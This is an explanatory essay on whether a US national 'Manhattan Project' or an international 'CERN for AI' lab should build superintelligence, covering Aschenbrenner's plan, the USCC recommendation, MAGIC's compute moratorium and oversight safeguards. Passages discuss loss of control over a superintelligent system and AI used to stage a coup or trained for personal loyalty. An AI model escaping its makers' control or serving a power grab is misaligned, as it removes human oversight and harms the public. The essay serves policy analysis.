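# A Manhattan Project or a CERN for AI: who should build superintelligence

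## What the two comparisons mean

A "Manhattan Project for AI" and a "CERN for AI" are two proposals for who should build the most powerful AI systems. They are named after the American programme that made the atomic bomb and the particle physics centre near Geneva. Under a Manhattan Project for AI, one government, in practice that of the United States, would direct the work. Under a CERN for AI, several states would jointly own and oversee a laboratory. Either way, a public institution would take over work that private companies do now. People who use these names often mean quite different things by them.

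Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all intellectual work. According to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, came up with the term in 2001 for a book by Ben Goertzel, not knowing that a writer named Gubrud had already used it. Nobody has settled exactly what counts as AGI. Demis Hassabis, another DeepMind co-founder, describes it as a system that can do pretty much any cognitive task a human can. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks and colleagues (2025) compare AI with a well-educated adult, dividing the adult's abilities into ten parts that each count for 10% of the score. They measure these abilities with tests adapted from those psychologists give to people. They found that the models of October 2025 had a narrower range of abilities than an educated person but were far better at some tasks.

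Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans in almost every field. Some writers drop the "almost". The Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw*, for example, reserves the word for an AI that surpasses people in every cognitive field. The step from AGI to superintelligence matters a good deal for the choice of institution. A machine as good as a competent engineer is a valuable product, but a government may not want anyone else to own one that outdoes every engineer, general and codebreaker at once. The makers of such a machine also might not be able to stop it if it acted against their wishes, which people in the field call loss of control.

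In late 2026, private companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic build the strongest models. The historian Adam Tooze points out in his Financial Times column *AI Is Not the New "Manhattan Project"* (2026) that the technology grew out of the business of search engines and advertising algorithms. Technology companies first funded it with their own cash, then turned to Wall Street as the race towards AGI became more expensive.

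### The two originals

The US Army Corps of Engineers ran the Manhattan Project from 1942, mostly under General Leslie Groves. Most Americans learned of it only after the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Manhattan Project Background Information and Preservation Work* puts the workforce at 130,000 at its peak. Wellerstein (2013), in *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?*, found a figure of 125,310 for June 1944 in a once-secret personnel report. Turnover was high, about a fifth of the construction force in an average month at Hanford, in Washington state, so he estimates that some 485,000 people had worked on the bomb by the end of the war. Few of them designed anything, since Los Alamos, the laboratory where the physicists worked, employed a couple of thousand people at most. Most of the others built or ran the huge plants at Hanford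 and at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. The project cost about $2 billion, a little under 1% of US spending on the war.

Britain and Canada took part in the Manhattan Project, but the United States was clearly in command. In August 1943 Roosevelt and Churchill agreed to pool their countries' work and not to use the bomb against anyone without each other's consent. The same agreement gave the United States a veto over Britain's commercial use of atomic energy after the war.

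Many of the scientists believed, mostly wrongly, that they were racing Hitler. According to a 2022 article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Hitler decided against a crash programme in June 1942, when his armaments chief and his physicists expected a bomb to take three or four years, too long to affect the war. Meanwhile, Soviet spies got into the American project, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

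CERN, the European Organization for Nuclear Research, was created by a treaty that nine countries signed in Paris on 1 July 1953. Three more countries signed later, and the organisation came into being on 29 September 1954. Under the treaty, CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953), the laboratory does no military work and makes its results public. Each member state has one vote in a governing Council. Most decisions need a simple majority, but new programmes and the appointment of a Director-General need two thirds of all member states. The staff may not accept instructions from any government.

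CERN now has 25 member states, which pay according to national income. Of the 1.23 billion Swiss francs due in 2026, CERN's scale of contributions assigns about 20% to Germany and less than 0.2% to Estonia, but the two have equal votes. States can also leave, as Yugoslavia did in 1961 and Spain did in 1969, though Spain rejoined in 1983. The United States is only an observer, and China has a co-operation agreement, according to CERN's *Our Member States*. Americans lose very little by staying outside. CERN (2025) counted 2,101 users from institutes in the United States at the end of 2024, more than from any member state.

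### Four questions to ask of any proposal

Because each name can refer to many different plans, it helps to ask the same questions about every plan: which states are members, whether anyone else may build superintelligence, what the institution is for, and who is in charge of it.

| | Manhattan Project | CERN | AI companies in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which states belong? | The United States, with Britain and Canada as partners | 25 member states | None; the companies have private owners |
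| May anyone else build? | The project had no power to forbid foreign programmes | Yes; national laboratories carry on alongside it | Yes, and rivals do |
| What is it for? | A weapon for the war | Basic research, open to all | Products to sell, with AGI as the goal for several |
| Who gives the orders? | The president, through the Army | The Council, through a Director-General | Chief executives and boards |

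The names are most misleading about who else may build superintelligence. The Manhattan Project had no authority over physicists in Germany or the Soviet Union, and CERN has never sought authority over those in the United States. Yet some plans described as a CERN for AI, such as the proposed Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC), depend on a moratorium, a legal ban on training AI above a set limit anywhere outside the authorised laboratory. Countries would have to agree to far more than they would for a shared research centre.

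The other answers can also be combined. A coalition lab, open only to allied and mostly democratic states, could have several owners, as CERN does, and work in secret on something with military uses, as Los Alamos did.

### What the two camps both believe

People who want a national project and people who want an international one often start from the same three debatable beliefs: that superintelligence may come soon, that it would give whoever has it decisive power, and that companies should not control it alone.

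*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) argues that "as general as a human" makes no sense as a goal, because human thinking is not general in any meaningful way. It adds that a definition of AGI is hardly a definition if nobody can measure whether a machine meets it. If the paper is right, the question of how soon AGI will arrive is muddled. This probably weakens the case for a public institution less than it seems to, because a government that fears a machine able to break its ciphers or design a pathogen need not care whether the machine counts as general. The vagueness is a problem for anyone writing a law, though, because inspectors cannot enforce a ban on something that experts define in five ways. They have a better chance if they count chips or training compute, the total arithmetic that goes into training a model.

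Other critics dispute the belief in decisive power. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* stresses that AI is a general-purpose technology, which makes it fundamentally different from nuclear technology. Electricity, the usual example of a general-purpose technology, changed every army and economy without making any one country master of the rest. Believers in decisive power can accept this about today's AI and still hold that superintelligence would be different, because a machine that does research better than people could turn a small lead into a large one. The disagreement is therefore about whether a rival some months behind could still catch up. History is little help in settling this, because no earlier general-purpose technology could improve itself.

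Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, expects a government project. In *The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he objects that company control would mean "random CEOs (or random nonprofit boards) with the nuclear button". *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, lists electricity, aerospace and the internet as industries that mattered enormously but were not taken over by a Manhattan Project. One reply is that AI has a choke-point those industries lacked, because an enemy who steals a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, has the model. The risk of theft is a good reason for the state to guard AI labs but a weaker reason to own them, since governments have long trusted private contractors with military secrets.

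There are also many options between leaving companies alone and replacing them. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, and one group of them draws on the regulation of nuclear power. Under that model, operators keep running their plants but must show an outside regulator that certain risks stay below a preset limit. Sam Altman and others at OpenAI have called for an international agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. Such an agency would leave OpenAI in business, and Tooze notes that when the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic warned of existential risks, people quickly suspected them of wanting rules that would protect their own fragile monopoly. The suspicion may be fair, but the warnings could still be true.

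### Where the comparisons break down

Writers have compared AI to electricity, the Industrial Revolution, contact with extraterrestrials and at least fifty other things. The dominant comparison is to nuclear weapons, according to the political scientist Rebecca Gibbons. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) collects examples, including a 2024 recommendation to Congress from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission and a February 2025 remark by the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, who called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". She thinks such talk is misdirecting AI policy and has left command and control, safety, and the Manhattan Project framing itself under-examined.

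Gibbons finds the comparison useful up to a point when it comes to command. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, which polls show most Americans dislike. The head of a leading AI company can likewise decide, more or less alone, to release a model that might eventually harm millions. But a missile kills directly and within half an hour, while a released model does harm indirectly, when people use it maliciously, for example in cyberattacks or to make biological weapons. Nothing in the nuclear world corresponds to putting a powerful and improvable tool on public sale. Gibbons wants the US government to have time and space to deal with these threats.

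Her argument about lone decision-makers also counts against a national project if the president directed it, because the decision would pass from one individual to another unless Congress required a second signature. Her argument about release favors a national project, because a state laboratory could decline to sell its best model. That would avoid much of the danger that follows release, though theft and loss of control would still be risks.

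Hatz is more favorable to the analogy. She accepts the usual differences: AI is software and hard to detect, private industry leads it, it moves fast, and there is no shared view of its dangers like the one that followed Hiroshima. But she argues that a failed comparison can be useful because people learn why a successful nuclear policy would not work for AI. Old proposals for controlling atomic energy also remind people that serious politicians once considered very radical ideas.

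The Manhattan Project had one product, the atomic bomb, and one customer, the US Army. A test in July 1945 proved that the bomb worked. The same AI model, by contrast, can write software for a bank, help a doctor and look for holes in an enemy's network, so a government that took over the leading laboratories would also have to decide what to do about their paying customers. AI also has no agreed finish line, because the definitions of superintelligence are unsettled. Tooze (2026), in *Against historic normalization*, reports a colleague's observation that winding down the Manhattan Project would not have crashed the stock market. Investors have now put so much money into AI that a halt might, which gives a government a strong reason to keep going even if its own safety advisers want to stop.

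CERN fails as a model for a different reason. It has never had a monopoly on a dangerous technology. Its members can publish everything because a rival who reads about a new particle gains no weapon. For the same reason, they can let Americans and Chinese in as guests, and no one has to check whether a country is secretly building a collider. A superintelligence laboratory would have to reverse much of this. It could hardly publish its model weights, since anyone who copied them would have the system. The CERN Convention also lets a member withhold any information it considers sensitive for its own security. That clause causes little trouble in particle physics, but in a superintelligence laboratory it might cover nearly everything worth sharing.

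The closer nuclear precedent for an international monopoly is the failed Baruch Plan, which the United States put to the United Nations in 1946. An international body would have controlled the raw materials for bombs and carried out all dangerous nuclear work itself. The Soviet Union refused because it saw the plan as a way to make the American lead permanent. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose study Hatz summarises, conclude that a country should not expect its rivals to find a proposal fair if it locks in that country's technological advantage. American companies lead in AI now, so a joint laboratory that began with their models would face the same objection from Beijing.

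## How a US national project would work

To build superintelligence alone, the United States would need Congress, a handful of companies and the national security agencies to work together, but it would not need Beijing's consent. The best-known account of how that might happen is Aschenbrenner's "The Project", from June 2024. His main claim, which he calls "not normative, but descriptive", is that Washington will take charge of superintelligence once officials grasp what it is. He also argues that every alternative is worse, so he is both predicting a government project and advocating one. It helps to judge the prediction and the advocacy separately, because he could be right about only one of them.

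### From alarm to merger

Aschenbrenner expects fear to start the process. He compares it to March 2020, when New York's mayor was still telling people to go to Broadway shows, and a few weeks later Congress had appropriated more than 10% of GDP. As AI models improve, he expects officials to start taking them seriously in the same way, late and in sudden jumps. He then expects a shock, such as a model that helps novices make bioweapons or hacks critical systems by itself. The shock could also be the discovery of Chinese spies inside the leading labs, which he thinks is fairly likely to be a large part of the trigger.

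In the scenario in Situational Awareness, the labs then merge "voluntarily" (the quotation marks are Aschenbrenner's). He doubts that researchers will be on the military payroll. He imagines something closer to the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, perhaps a joint venture between the cloud companies, the AI labs and the government, which Congress would fund with trillions of dollars.

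A president might be able to make it very hard for companies to refuse to take part. The Defense Production Act lets the president compel companies to accept contracts that national defence requires, and control the distribution of essential materials. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) points out in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* that a government that used these powers to take most of the chips would in effect ban large training runs everywhere else in the country, without nationalising any company. Whether the Act allows this without help from Congress or the courts is disputed.

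The core research team, a few hundred people, would then move to a secure site. They would work in rooms built for classified material, face extreme vetting and constant monitoring, and be less free to quit. The government would also guard the data centres. Aschenbrenner insists on a proper chain of command but says little about it beyond suggesting that the Senate confirm the key officials. He wants to avoid repeating the Manhattan Project, which was kept secret even from the vice president. Once the most dangerous period had passed, the companies could go back to selling civilian products, much as Boeing turned its work on bombers into the 707 airliner.

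Two rings of other countries would surround the project. The inner ring would be an alliance of democracies, modeled on the Quebec Agreement, Roosevelt and Churchill's atomic pact of 1943. Britain would bring Google DeepMind, Japan and South Korea would bring their parts of the chip supply chain, and the allies together would provide some check on how the US used the result. The outer ring would include non-democracies. They would get a share of the peaceful benefits and a promise that nobody would use superintelligence offensively against them. In return, they would give up their own superintelligence projects and accept limits on dangerous uses. The precedent is the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them in exchange for help with nuclear power. The deal looks weak for the outer ring, though, because a country that gave up its project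 and later decided that the Americans had cheated would probably be unable to catch up.

Aschenbrenner expected the mood in Washington to turn sombre around 2026 or 2027 and the project to be under way between late 2026 and 2028. He expected AI to be making a decade's progress in AI research each year by 2028 or 2029, and superintelligence to follow by 2030. As of December 2026, the period he gave for the government project has only just begun, so it is too early to call that forecast wrong. Dubach found in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* that by 21 May 2026 most of his forecasts about technology and infrastructure had come true or were on course, while most of the political ones had not. The labs had not merged, Congress had not approved trillions in spending, the democracies had not formed a coalition, and export controls had loosened.

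*Situational awareness a two year scorecard*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, also treats the forecast of a government project as unresolved. It marks as plainly wrong Aschenbrenner's forecast that secret algorithms would give the United States a durable lead over openly released models. The Chinese models DeepSeek V4 and Qwen 3.7 Max came within about three to six months of the best closed ones, at a fraction of the price. A secure site can protect a lead only to the extent that the lead depends on secrets. If a rival can reach the same point by its own work half a year later, security protects a lead of only roughly half a year. Aschenbrenner could answer that half a year is a great deal when AI is improving itself, and on his assumptions it would be.

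### What the Commission asked for

US government advisers came closest to requesting such a project in November 2024, when the *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) recommended that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. This was the first of the report's 32 recommendations, and the commission's members voted for the report unanimously. Congress set up the twelve-member commission in 2000 to study the security side of trade with China.

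The Commission defines the project's goal, AGI, as systems "as good as or better than human capabilities across all cognitive domains" that would also surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. This definition is odd because it combines what most people mean by AGI with superintelligence. A system could achieve the first and fall well short of the second, so an official funding the project would not know when it had met its goal.

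The Commission named two tools. The first is authority for the executive branch to sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data centre companies, and funding for those contracts. Congress usually funds agencies a year at a time, and a company is more willing to build a huge data centre if the order doesn't depend on next year's budget. The second is a "DX" rating, which the secretary of defense would assign to the things AI needs. DX is the top grade in the system that puts defence orders ahead of other customers' orders, so a chip supplier would have to fill a DX order first.

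The Commission's recommendation includes little else. Tong noted in *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative*, a Reuters story from the day of release, that the Commission gave no specific investment strategy. The recommendation also does not cover how to keep AGI under control, who would give it orders, or whether allies would take part. Aschenbrenner treats safety and command as the hard part, while the Commission treats the project as a matter of procurement.

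The Commission does not seem to have repeated its request in public, since none of the public items in the USCC's *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2025 Recommendations* (2025) calls for an AGI programme. The national goal it proposed that year was "Quantum First" by 2030, which Breaking Defense's *Congress should establish, fund new quantum tech initiative to beat China* (2025) led with. On AI chips, the Commission wanted the United States to rent China access through the cloud instead of selling it the hardware. One item, on advanced technology competition with China, is classified and could include the AGI request.

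The USCC's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026) came out on 18 November, with a chapter on China's bid to control AI "from Wafer to Weights". Radio Free Asia's summary of the 30 recommendations includes security checks on Chinese open-weight models in sensitive American uses, and a rule that exporters of advanced chips to China certify that the sales do not crowd out American needs. The summary does not mention an AGI programme, though it may have left one out. Randall Schriver and Michael Kuiken, the two commissioners who discussed the AGI proposal in Axios' *US China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025), are now the Commission's chair and vice chair, so a change of leadership would not obviously explain the proposal's absence.

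A better one may be that the Commission now sees the contest differently. The USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), a working paper from March, still quotes the 2024 definition of AGI, but its concern is that China will spread cheap open models through its factories, collect data from them, and build an advantage that limits on training compute cannot affect. A crash programme to reach AGI first would do little to prevent this.

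### Keeping it secure and being able to stop

The most detailed argument for state involvement is about theft. For *America's Superintelligence Project*, Harris and Harris (2025) spent a year interviewing more than 100 people, including lab researchers, former special forces operators and constitutional lawyers. They conclude that Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated every leading American lab. One researcher described a running joke that their employer was the leading Chinese AI lab, because China was probably spying on all of it.

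The argument goes beyond weak security. American agencies are not allowed to spy on American companies, but Chinese agencies are willing to, so at any given moment the Chinese government may know more about OpenAI's progress than the US government does. Harris and Harris describe a plausible outcome in which an American lab gets close to superintelligence, and China copies what it needs, quietly sabotages the lab's further work, and gives the stolen material to its own companies to finish. If they are right, the United States has no lead until its labs are secure. Securing them would be slow, because key parts of data centres come from Chinese factories, most advanced chips come from Taiwan, and moving either supply chain would take years. They therefore want work on a new, purpose-built data centre to begin well before anyone can be sure it will be needed.

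Much of this comes from unnamed insiders, and the published text has redactions, so outsiders cannot check the claim about every lab. The public record supports a weaker but still troubling claim. Harris and Harris cite a former Google engineer who stole AI secrets for Chinese firms, and Chinese state-backed hackers who obtained a Microsoft key that gave access to customers' cloud data.

A national project's security measures would also have drawbacks. Harris and Harris say that a large fraction of the researchers at American labs are Chinese nationals. Strict vetting would exclude many of them, and some would presumably take their skills to the competition. A single site would also put all the secrets in one place, and Soviet spies got into the original Manhattan Project despite the Army's precautions. Harris and Harris say the government could start on many of their proposed measures immediately,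 without a full national project.

They also accept that superintelligence may turn out to be uncontrollable, in which case even perfect security would not prevent a disaster. Hastings-Woodhouse starts from this problem. She takes no position on whether the government should centralise AGI development, but asks what a project would need if it did. Drawing partly on interviews with experts, she argues that the project's leaders must stay willing to give up the race if the evidence indicates that nobody can win it safely. Most of her seven safeguards are meant to get that evidence to someone who can act on it.

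Technical staff would report on a fixed schedule, and also whenever a model showed a capability on a pre-agreed list or "effective compute" (training compute adjusted for better algorithms) grew by a set factor. The range for that factor comes from the companies' own frameworks, under which OpenAI tested at every doubling, Anthropic at every fourfold increase and Google DeepMind at every sixfold one. Emergency reporting would be modelled partly on CRITIC, a US system set up in 1959 to rush urgent intelligence to the president. In its first year, CRITIC cut the delay from nine and a half hours to under an hour. Staff with safety worries could pursue them anonymously through a representative.

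Both technicians and leaders could order an emergency pause. Development would also stop at set checkpoints until the team had made a positive case that the next stage was safe. A board of technical experts, with legal authority from Congress, could refuse permission to train a new model or to give an existing one more access. The board would also limit how much research the AI systems could do by themselves. Separate staff would audit the project and estimate the chance of catastrophe. Others would work on ways to verify an international agreement, in case the project needed one.

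The remaining safeguard is a geopolitics division, which would track rival programmes and write plans for events such as the theft of model weights or a power grab from inside. It may matter more than the others, because a pause depends on leaders being willing to hold it. If they think China is three weeks behind, they will be tempted to skip the checkpoint. Overestimating a rival is therefore a safety failure, and clever people make this mistake easily, as the Manhattan Project's scientists did when they thought they were racing Hitler. A secret project would struggle to correct such a mistake, since few outsiders can see the intelligence and the insiders' budget depends on it.

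The board is the other weak point. Congress would have to give a group of scientists the power to overrule a president on what he regards as the country's most important weapon, during what he regards as a race. Congress could write that law, but it is harder to say whether a president would obey it in a crisis.

### What public money would add

When the Manhattan Project began, no company was going to build an atomic bomb on its own account. AI is different, and a rough calculation shows by how much. The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* repeats Aschenbrenner's figure that the Manhattan Project cost 0.4% of US output at its peak, and puts the modern equivalent at about $100 billion a year. American output is now somewhat over $30 trillion, so the number should be a little higher:

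0.004 × $31 trillion ≈ $124 billion a year.

In November 2026, Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion. Four such quarters would total $463 billion, or 3.7 times the Manhattan Project's funding in its best-funded year. This comparison is crude because Nvidia sells worldwide and keeps much of the revenue as profit, while its sales exclude most of what AI development costs in buildings, electricity and staff. But no reasonable adjustment would make the Manhattan Project's funding look large by comparison.

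Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power, estimated in 2025 that a national project could carry out a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2027, around 10,000 times the training compute of GPT-4, OpenAI's best model of 2023. Hastings-Woodhouse cites forecasts that the industry could reach that scale by 2030 without a national project. These estimates imply that a project would have reached it two or three years sooner. The gain would be smaller now, because the government did not start in 2025 and private investment has exceeded even Aschenbrenner's projections.

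A government that wanted to speed up AI development would contribute mainly by giving orders. It could put chips that are now spread across competing companies into one training run, speed up permits and power lines, and use DX ratings to have its orders filled first. These measures would take chips from other users, including the hospitals and banks that rent the same data centres, because they would not increase the supply in the short run.

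Public money would make a clearer difference where no investor wants to spend. A company that delays a model for six months to study it loses customers, while a state laboratory can treat the delay as part of its job. Investors also have little reason to fund the secure data centre that Harris and Harris want, since it would be a poor investment until it was needed. This is a decent argument for a national project, but it favours a slow and careful one rather than the race the Commission asked for.

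### Concentration of power

The main domestic objection is that a national project would give a few people in Washington more power than anyone in a democracy should have. Harris and Harris favour strong state involvement, but warn that the traditional checks and balances were not designed for superintelligence. They want safeguards like those on nuclear weapons, so that no person or group could use it unchecked. They also want an economic "offramp" so that ordinary Americans eventually get the benefits.

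Aschenbrenner replies that somebody will hold this power, and that the constitution has a better record than any company. The US military could already seize the country, but laws, courts, elections and habits, including that of generals refusing illegal orders, have prevented it for a couple of centuries. He writes that special governance structures at AI labs "collapsed the first time they were tested", presumably referring to November 2023, when OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Sam Altman, who was back in charge within a week. He adds that nobody proposes to restrain the government's nuclear arsenal by letting private companies have their own.

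This is a strong argument against the companies, but a much less convincing defence of the project, because of a point he makes in a footnote. He says that a chief executive with superintelligence could stage a coup without employees' cooperation, because AI would already have replaced most of them. The same would be true of a president. A general's refusal to follow an illegal order matters because the order needs soldiers to carry it out, and courts have force because officials generally comply. If AI systems do the work of the soldiers and officials, these checks lose the people they depend on, so two centuries of success with human subordinates is weak evidence that the checks would still work.

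A merger would also remove some existing checks. The government can now investigate an AI company, the company can take the government to court, and rival labs can expose each other's failures. In a single secret project, the regulator and the builder would have the same boss. The allied countries in Aschenbrenner's inner ring, his Senate-confirmed officials and Hastings-Woodhouse's board would help a bit if they could see what the system was doing and whose instructions it followed. None of them could do much if the project's leaders had trained the system to be loyal to them personally.

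### What Washington has done so far

The Energy Department's Genesis Mission, which Trump launched by executive order in November 2025, is the programme that sounds most like a national project. The order likens the mission to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition. It directs the department to speed up science by joining the national laboratories' supercomputers and data into one platform, training scientific models on it, and using AI agents on problems such as fusion and critical materials. The order does not set AGI as a goal or put the department in charge of any AI company.

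Control over the companies has grown through federal oversight instead. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) describes an "unprecedented expansion of federal oversight" in a single month. Trump signed an order calling on developers to submit advanced models for voluntary review, and his administration imposed export controls that forced Anthropic to withdraw one of its Mythos models from the public. This resembles Aschenbrenner's forecast, which also included a "voluntary" element. The export controls also show that the government can take a model off the market without owning any of the company that made it.

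Ownership came up the same month, when Trump told reporters on 5 June that a partnership with the AI companies "would be a beautiful thing". Lichtenberg (2026), in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time*, observed that this brought him close to the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders on partial government ownership. Euronews' *Public ownership of AI?* (2026) reported that US officials were considering a stake, and according to Washington Examiner's *Trump blindsided some AI companies with government equity talk*, the idea surprised some of the companies. Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism Wants To Nationalize* (2026) mocked Republicans for embracing what they had called socialism throughout the Biden years. There was hostility on the right too, where Kyrylenko (2026), in *AI Bubble Fears Spark Bailout Debate As Trump Eyes Government Stakes*,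 objected in the conservative magazine The New American that stakes would concentrate still more power in Washington.

People on both sides of this debate use "nationalise" loosely. A minority stake would give the Treasury dividends and perhaps some votes, but it would not merge the labs, move the researchers to a secure site or settle who commands a superintelligence. By November the debate had become mixed with fears of an AI bubble and talk of bailouts, which suggests a path to public ownership that Aschenbrenner did not describe. He expected the government to step in because the technology had become frightening, but it might instead end up owning part of the industry because share prices had collapsed, with no plan for building superintelligence.

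## How a joint international lab would work

A joint international lab would divide control among several governments, whereas one government would still be in charge if the United States bought shares in the AI companies. However, many of the plans called "CERN for AI" are far more modest.

### Four meanings of "CERN for AI"

Some people who call for a "CERN for AI" mean a shared computer. In 2023 LAION, a German non-profit that publishes open datasets, petitioned for a publicly funded supercomputing centre with at least 100,000 advanced chips, where researchers could train open models. This version is the most like CERN, which builds machines that no university could afford and lets visiting scientists use them.

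Others mean a centre for safety research. Lewis Ho and colleagues proposed an "AI Safety Project" in *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023). It would give leading researchers computing power and access to AI companies' models so they could look for ways to make the models safe, while the companies carried on building them.

When European politicians call for a CERN for AI, they often mean a way to catch up with the Americans. In February 2025 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, announced a plan to raise €200 billion for AI, including €20 billion for very large data centres where European firms and scientists could train their own models. She likened the partnership to a CERN for AI.

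Miles Brundage, who used to advise OpenAI on its readiness for AGI, uses "CERN for AI" to mean a lab that builds the most advanced systems in the world. His *My recent lecture at Berkeley and a vision for a "CERN for AI"* describes a small coalition of companies and countries that would grow over time and pool its work in one civilian project. He summarizes the proposal as "The 5-4-5 Plan", after the top levels of three published scales. The coalition would first reach level 5 security for its model weights, then level 4 safety, and only then build level 5 capabilities and distribute smaller versions of the result around the world. He puts security first because thieves, including reckless ones, would probably steal any capabilities developed before it was in place.

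Brundage's main argument for merging is that the best security engineer and the best safety researcher can each help only one project today, which may not be the one with the strongest model. A merged project with a big lead could also take its time, since a small rival couldn't catch up even by ignoring safety altogether.

Only this last kind of lab is a real alternative to a national project. A shared computer or a safety centre could operate alongside an American Manhattan Project without changing who builds superintelligence. Many states would back a European competitor, but it would add another entrant to the race.

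### MAGIC: one lab and a ban on the rest

Brundage hopes that his coalition would gradually overtake other developers, while *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes that governments shut them down. Its proposed lab would be exclusive, safety-focused, secure and collective.

"Exclusive" refers to the moratorium that would leave MAGIC as the only builder of advanced AI. The law could set two limits on training compute. Above the lower limit, the "Frontier Threshold", a developer would face closer monitoring, strict reporting and regular audits by its own government. Above the higher limit, the "Horizon Threshold", training would be illegal by default. Narrow systems, such as those that read medical scans or detect fraud, could continue as before.

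Cloud companies, which rent out computing power, would be the first to enforce the limit on large training runs. Most AI developers used them in 2023, and Hausenloy and colleagues say the companies already track the size of training runs for billing and to enforce their own terms, so governments could order them to refuse large ones. Member states would check one another's enforcement. But Google both rents out computing power and trains its own models on it, so it would sometimes have to enforce the limit against itself. A developer could also evade the limit by splitting a run between several providers.

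In the longer term, members would control advanced chips. They would keep a directory of them and refuse to export the chips, their designs or the machines that make them to any country that stayed outside the treaty or broke it. Chips are easier to control than algorithms and data, which people can copy in secret, because chips are physical objects and every known way of training a large model needs a lot of them.

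"Safety-focused" means that MAGIC's scientists would start with existing models, at about the level of GPT-4, and try to build equally capable ones that are provably safe. If they succeeded, they would slowly move on to more capable models. If they failed, they would stop building and wait for new evidence or a breakthrough. Nobody knows how to prove that a large general-purpose model is safe, so the lab might spend many years at the first stage. In practice, MAGIC would then be a research institute combined with a ban on more capable models.

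The paper concedes a lack of "substantial empirical evidence supporting safer architectures" and argues mainly that such systems are possible in principle. One of its reasons is that humans are human-level systems and have not wiped themselves out. It also warns that safety research could backfire. If MAGIC learned to get the same ability from a smaller opaque model and the method leaked, someone could apply it to the largest models and make them much stronger.

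MAGIC would have security like a weapons laboratory's. It would keep its computers off the internet, divide its staff into groups that know only their own part of the work, and monitor their private lives. Staff who leaked information could go to prison, and scientists who left could not work on similar projects. The site would be somewhere neutral, perhaps Singapore, which has good relations with both Washington and Beijing. The paper cites the Manhattan Project as evidence that such secrecy can work. But that project hid its purpose only from the public, not from Soviet spies, and MAGIC would most need to keep out foreign intelligence services.

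"Collective" means that any country could join and share the benefits. The first benefits would be scientific results like those of AlphaFold, the DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins. Sharing a discovery with one more country costs almost nothing. General-purpose systems would come later, if the lab judged them safe, and members would then need a formula for dividing much larger profits.

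The United States and a few other countries that host most advanced AI development would first each pass a national moratorium. Those bans would become the basis of a treaty creating MAGIC. Hausenloy and colleagues set aside whether this is politically feasible, and they don't draft the laws. They point instead to the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty under which the world phased out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. That precedent makes the plan look somewhat better than it should, because the chemical industry was able to develop substitutes to sell, while MAGIC would look for a substitute only after imposing the ban.

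### How much computing the ban would cover

The paper suggests 10²⁴ FLOP as the size above which cloud companies should refuse a run. An H100, the Nvidia chip that was the industry's standard in 2023, can do about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second during training, or roughly 40% of its theoretical speed. For 1,000 of them:

1,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴ = 4 × 10¹⁷ operations per second

10²⁴ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁷) = 2.5 million seconds ≈ 29 days

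At $2 per chip per hour, a common rental price in 2025, the whole run would cost about $1.4 million. A start-up or a well-funded university could pay for that.

The limit of 10²⁴ FLOP was low even when the paper came out. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 20 times the limit, to train GPT-4, which it had released seven months earlier. Epoch estimates that Elon Musk's company xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, 500 times the limit, to train Grok 4, which it released in 2025. Companies rarely publish figures for the leading models of late 2026, but these models probably used at least as much. A government that adopted the limit today would outlaw the training of models that are several generations old, which many firms in many countries could train.

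As algorithms improve, developers can get the same ability from less computing, so a fixed limit would let through increasingly capable models. Hausenloy and colleagues would therefore lower the limit over time. Epoch researchers estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given level of performance was halving about every eight months. If that pace had continued for the three years after the Hausenloy paper, the limit would have needed to fall to about 4.4 × 10²² FLOP to stop the same models, and 1,000 H100s would reach that in about 31 hours. Hausenloy and colleagues acknowledge that this trend could eventually make a compute limit unworkable.

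### MacAskill's coalition lab

The philosopher William MacAskill sets out a much more American design in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*, which Forethought published in January 2026. He calls it work in progress and expects many of the details to be wrong. He models the project on Intelsat, the consortium that states founded in 1964 to run communications satellites, with the United States as the dominant partner.

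The lab would have nine founding members. Five are the English-speaking countries that already share intelligence: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The other four, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, matter to the supply of chips. MacAskill leaves out Taiwan, despite its chip factories, so that China is more likely to join later. The members overlap with Aschenbrenner's alliance of democracies, but MacAskill gives the allies formal votes and physical means of stopping the Americans. He suggests that the other democracies form a bloc before approaching Washington so that they can bargain harder.

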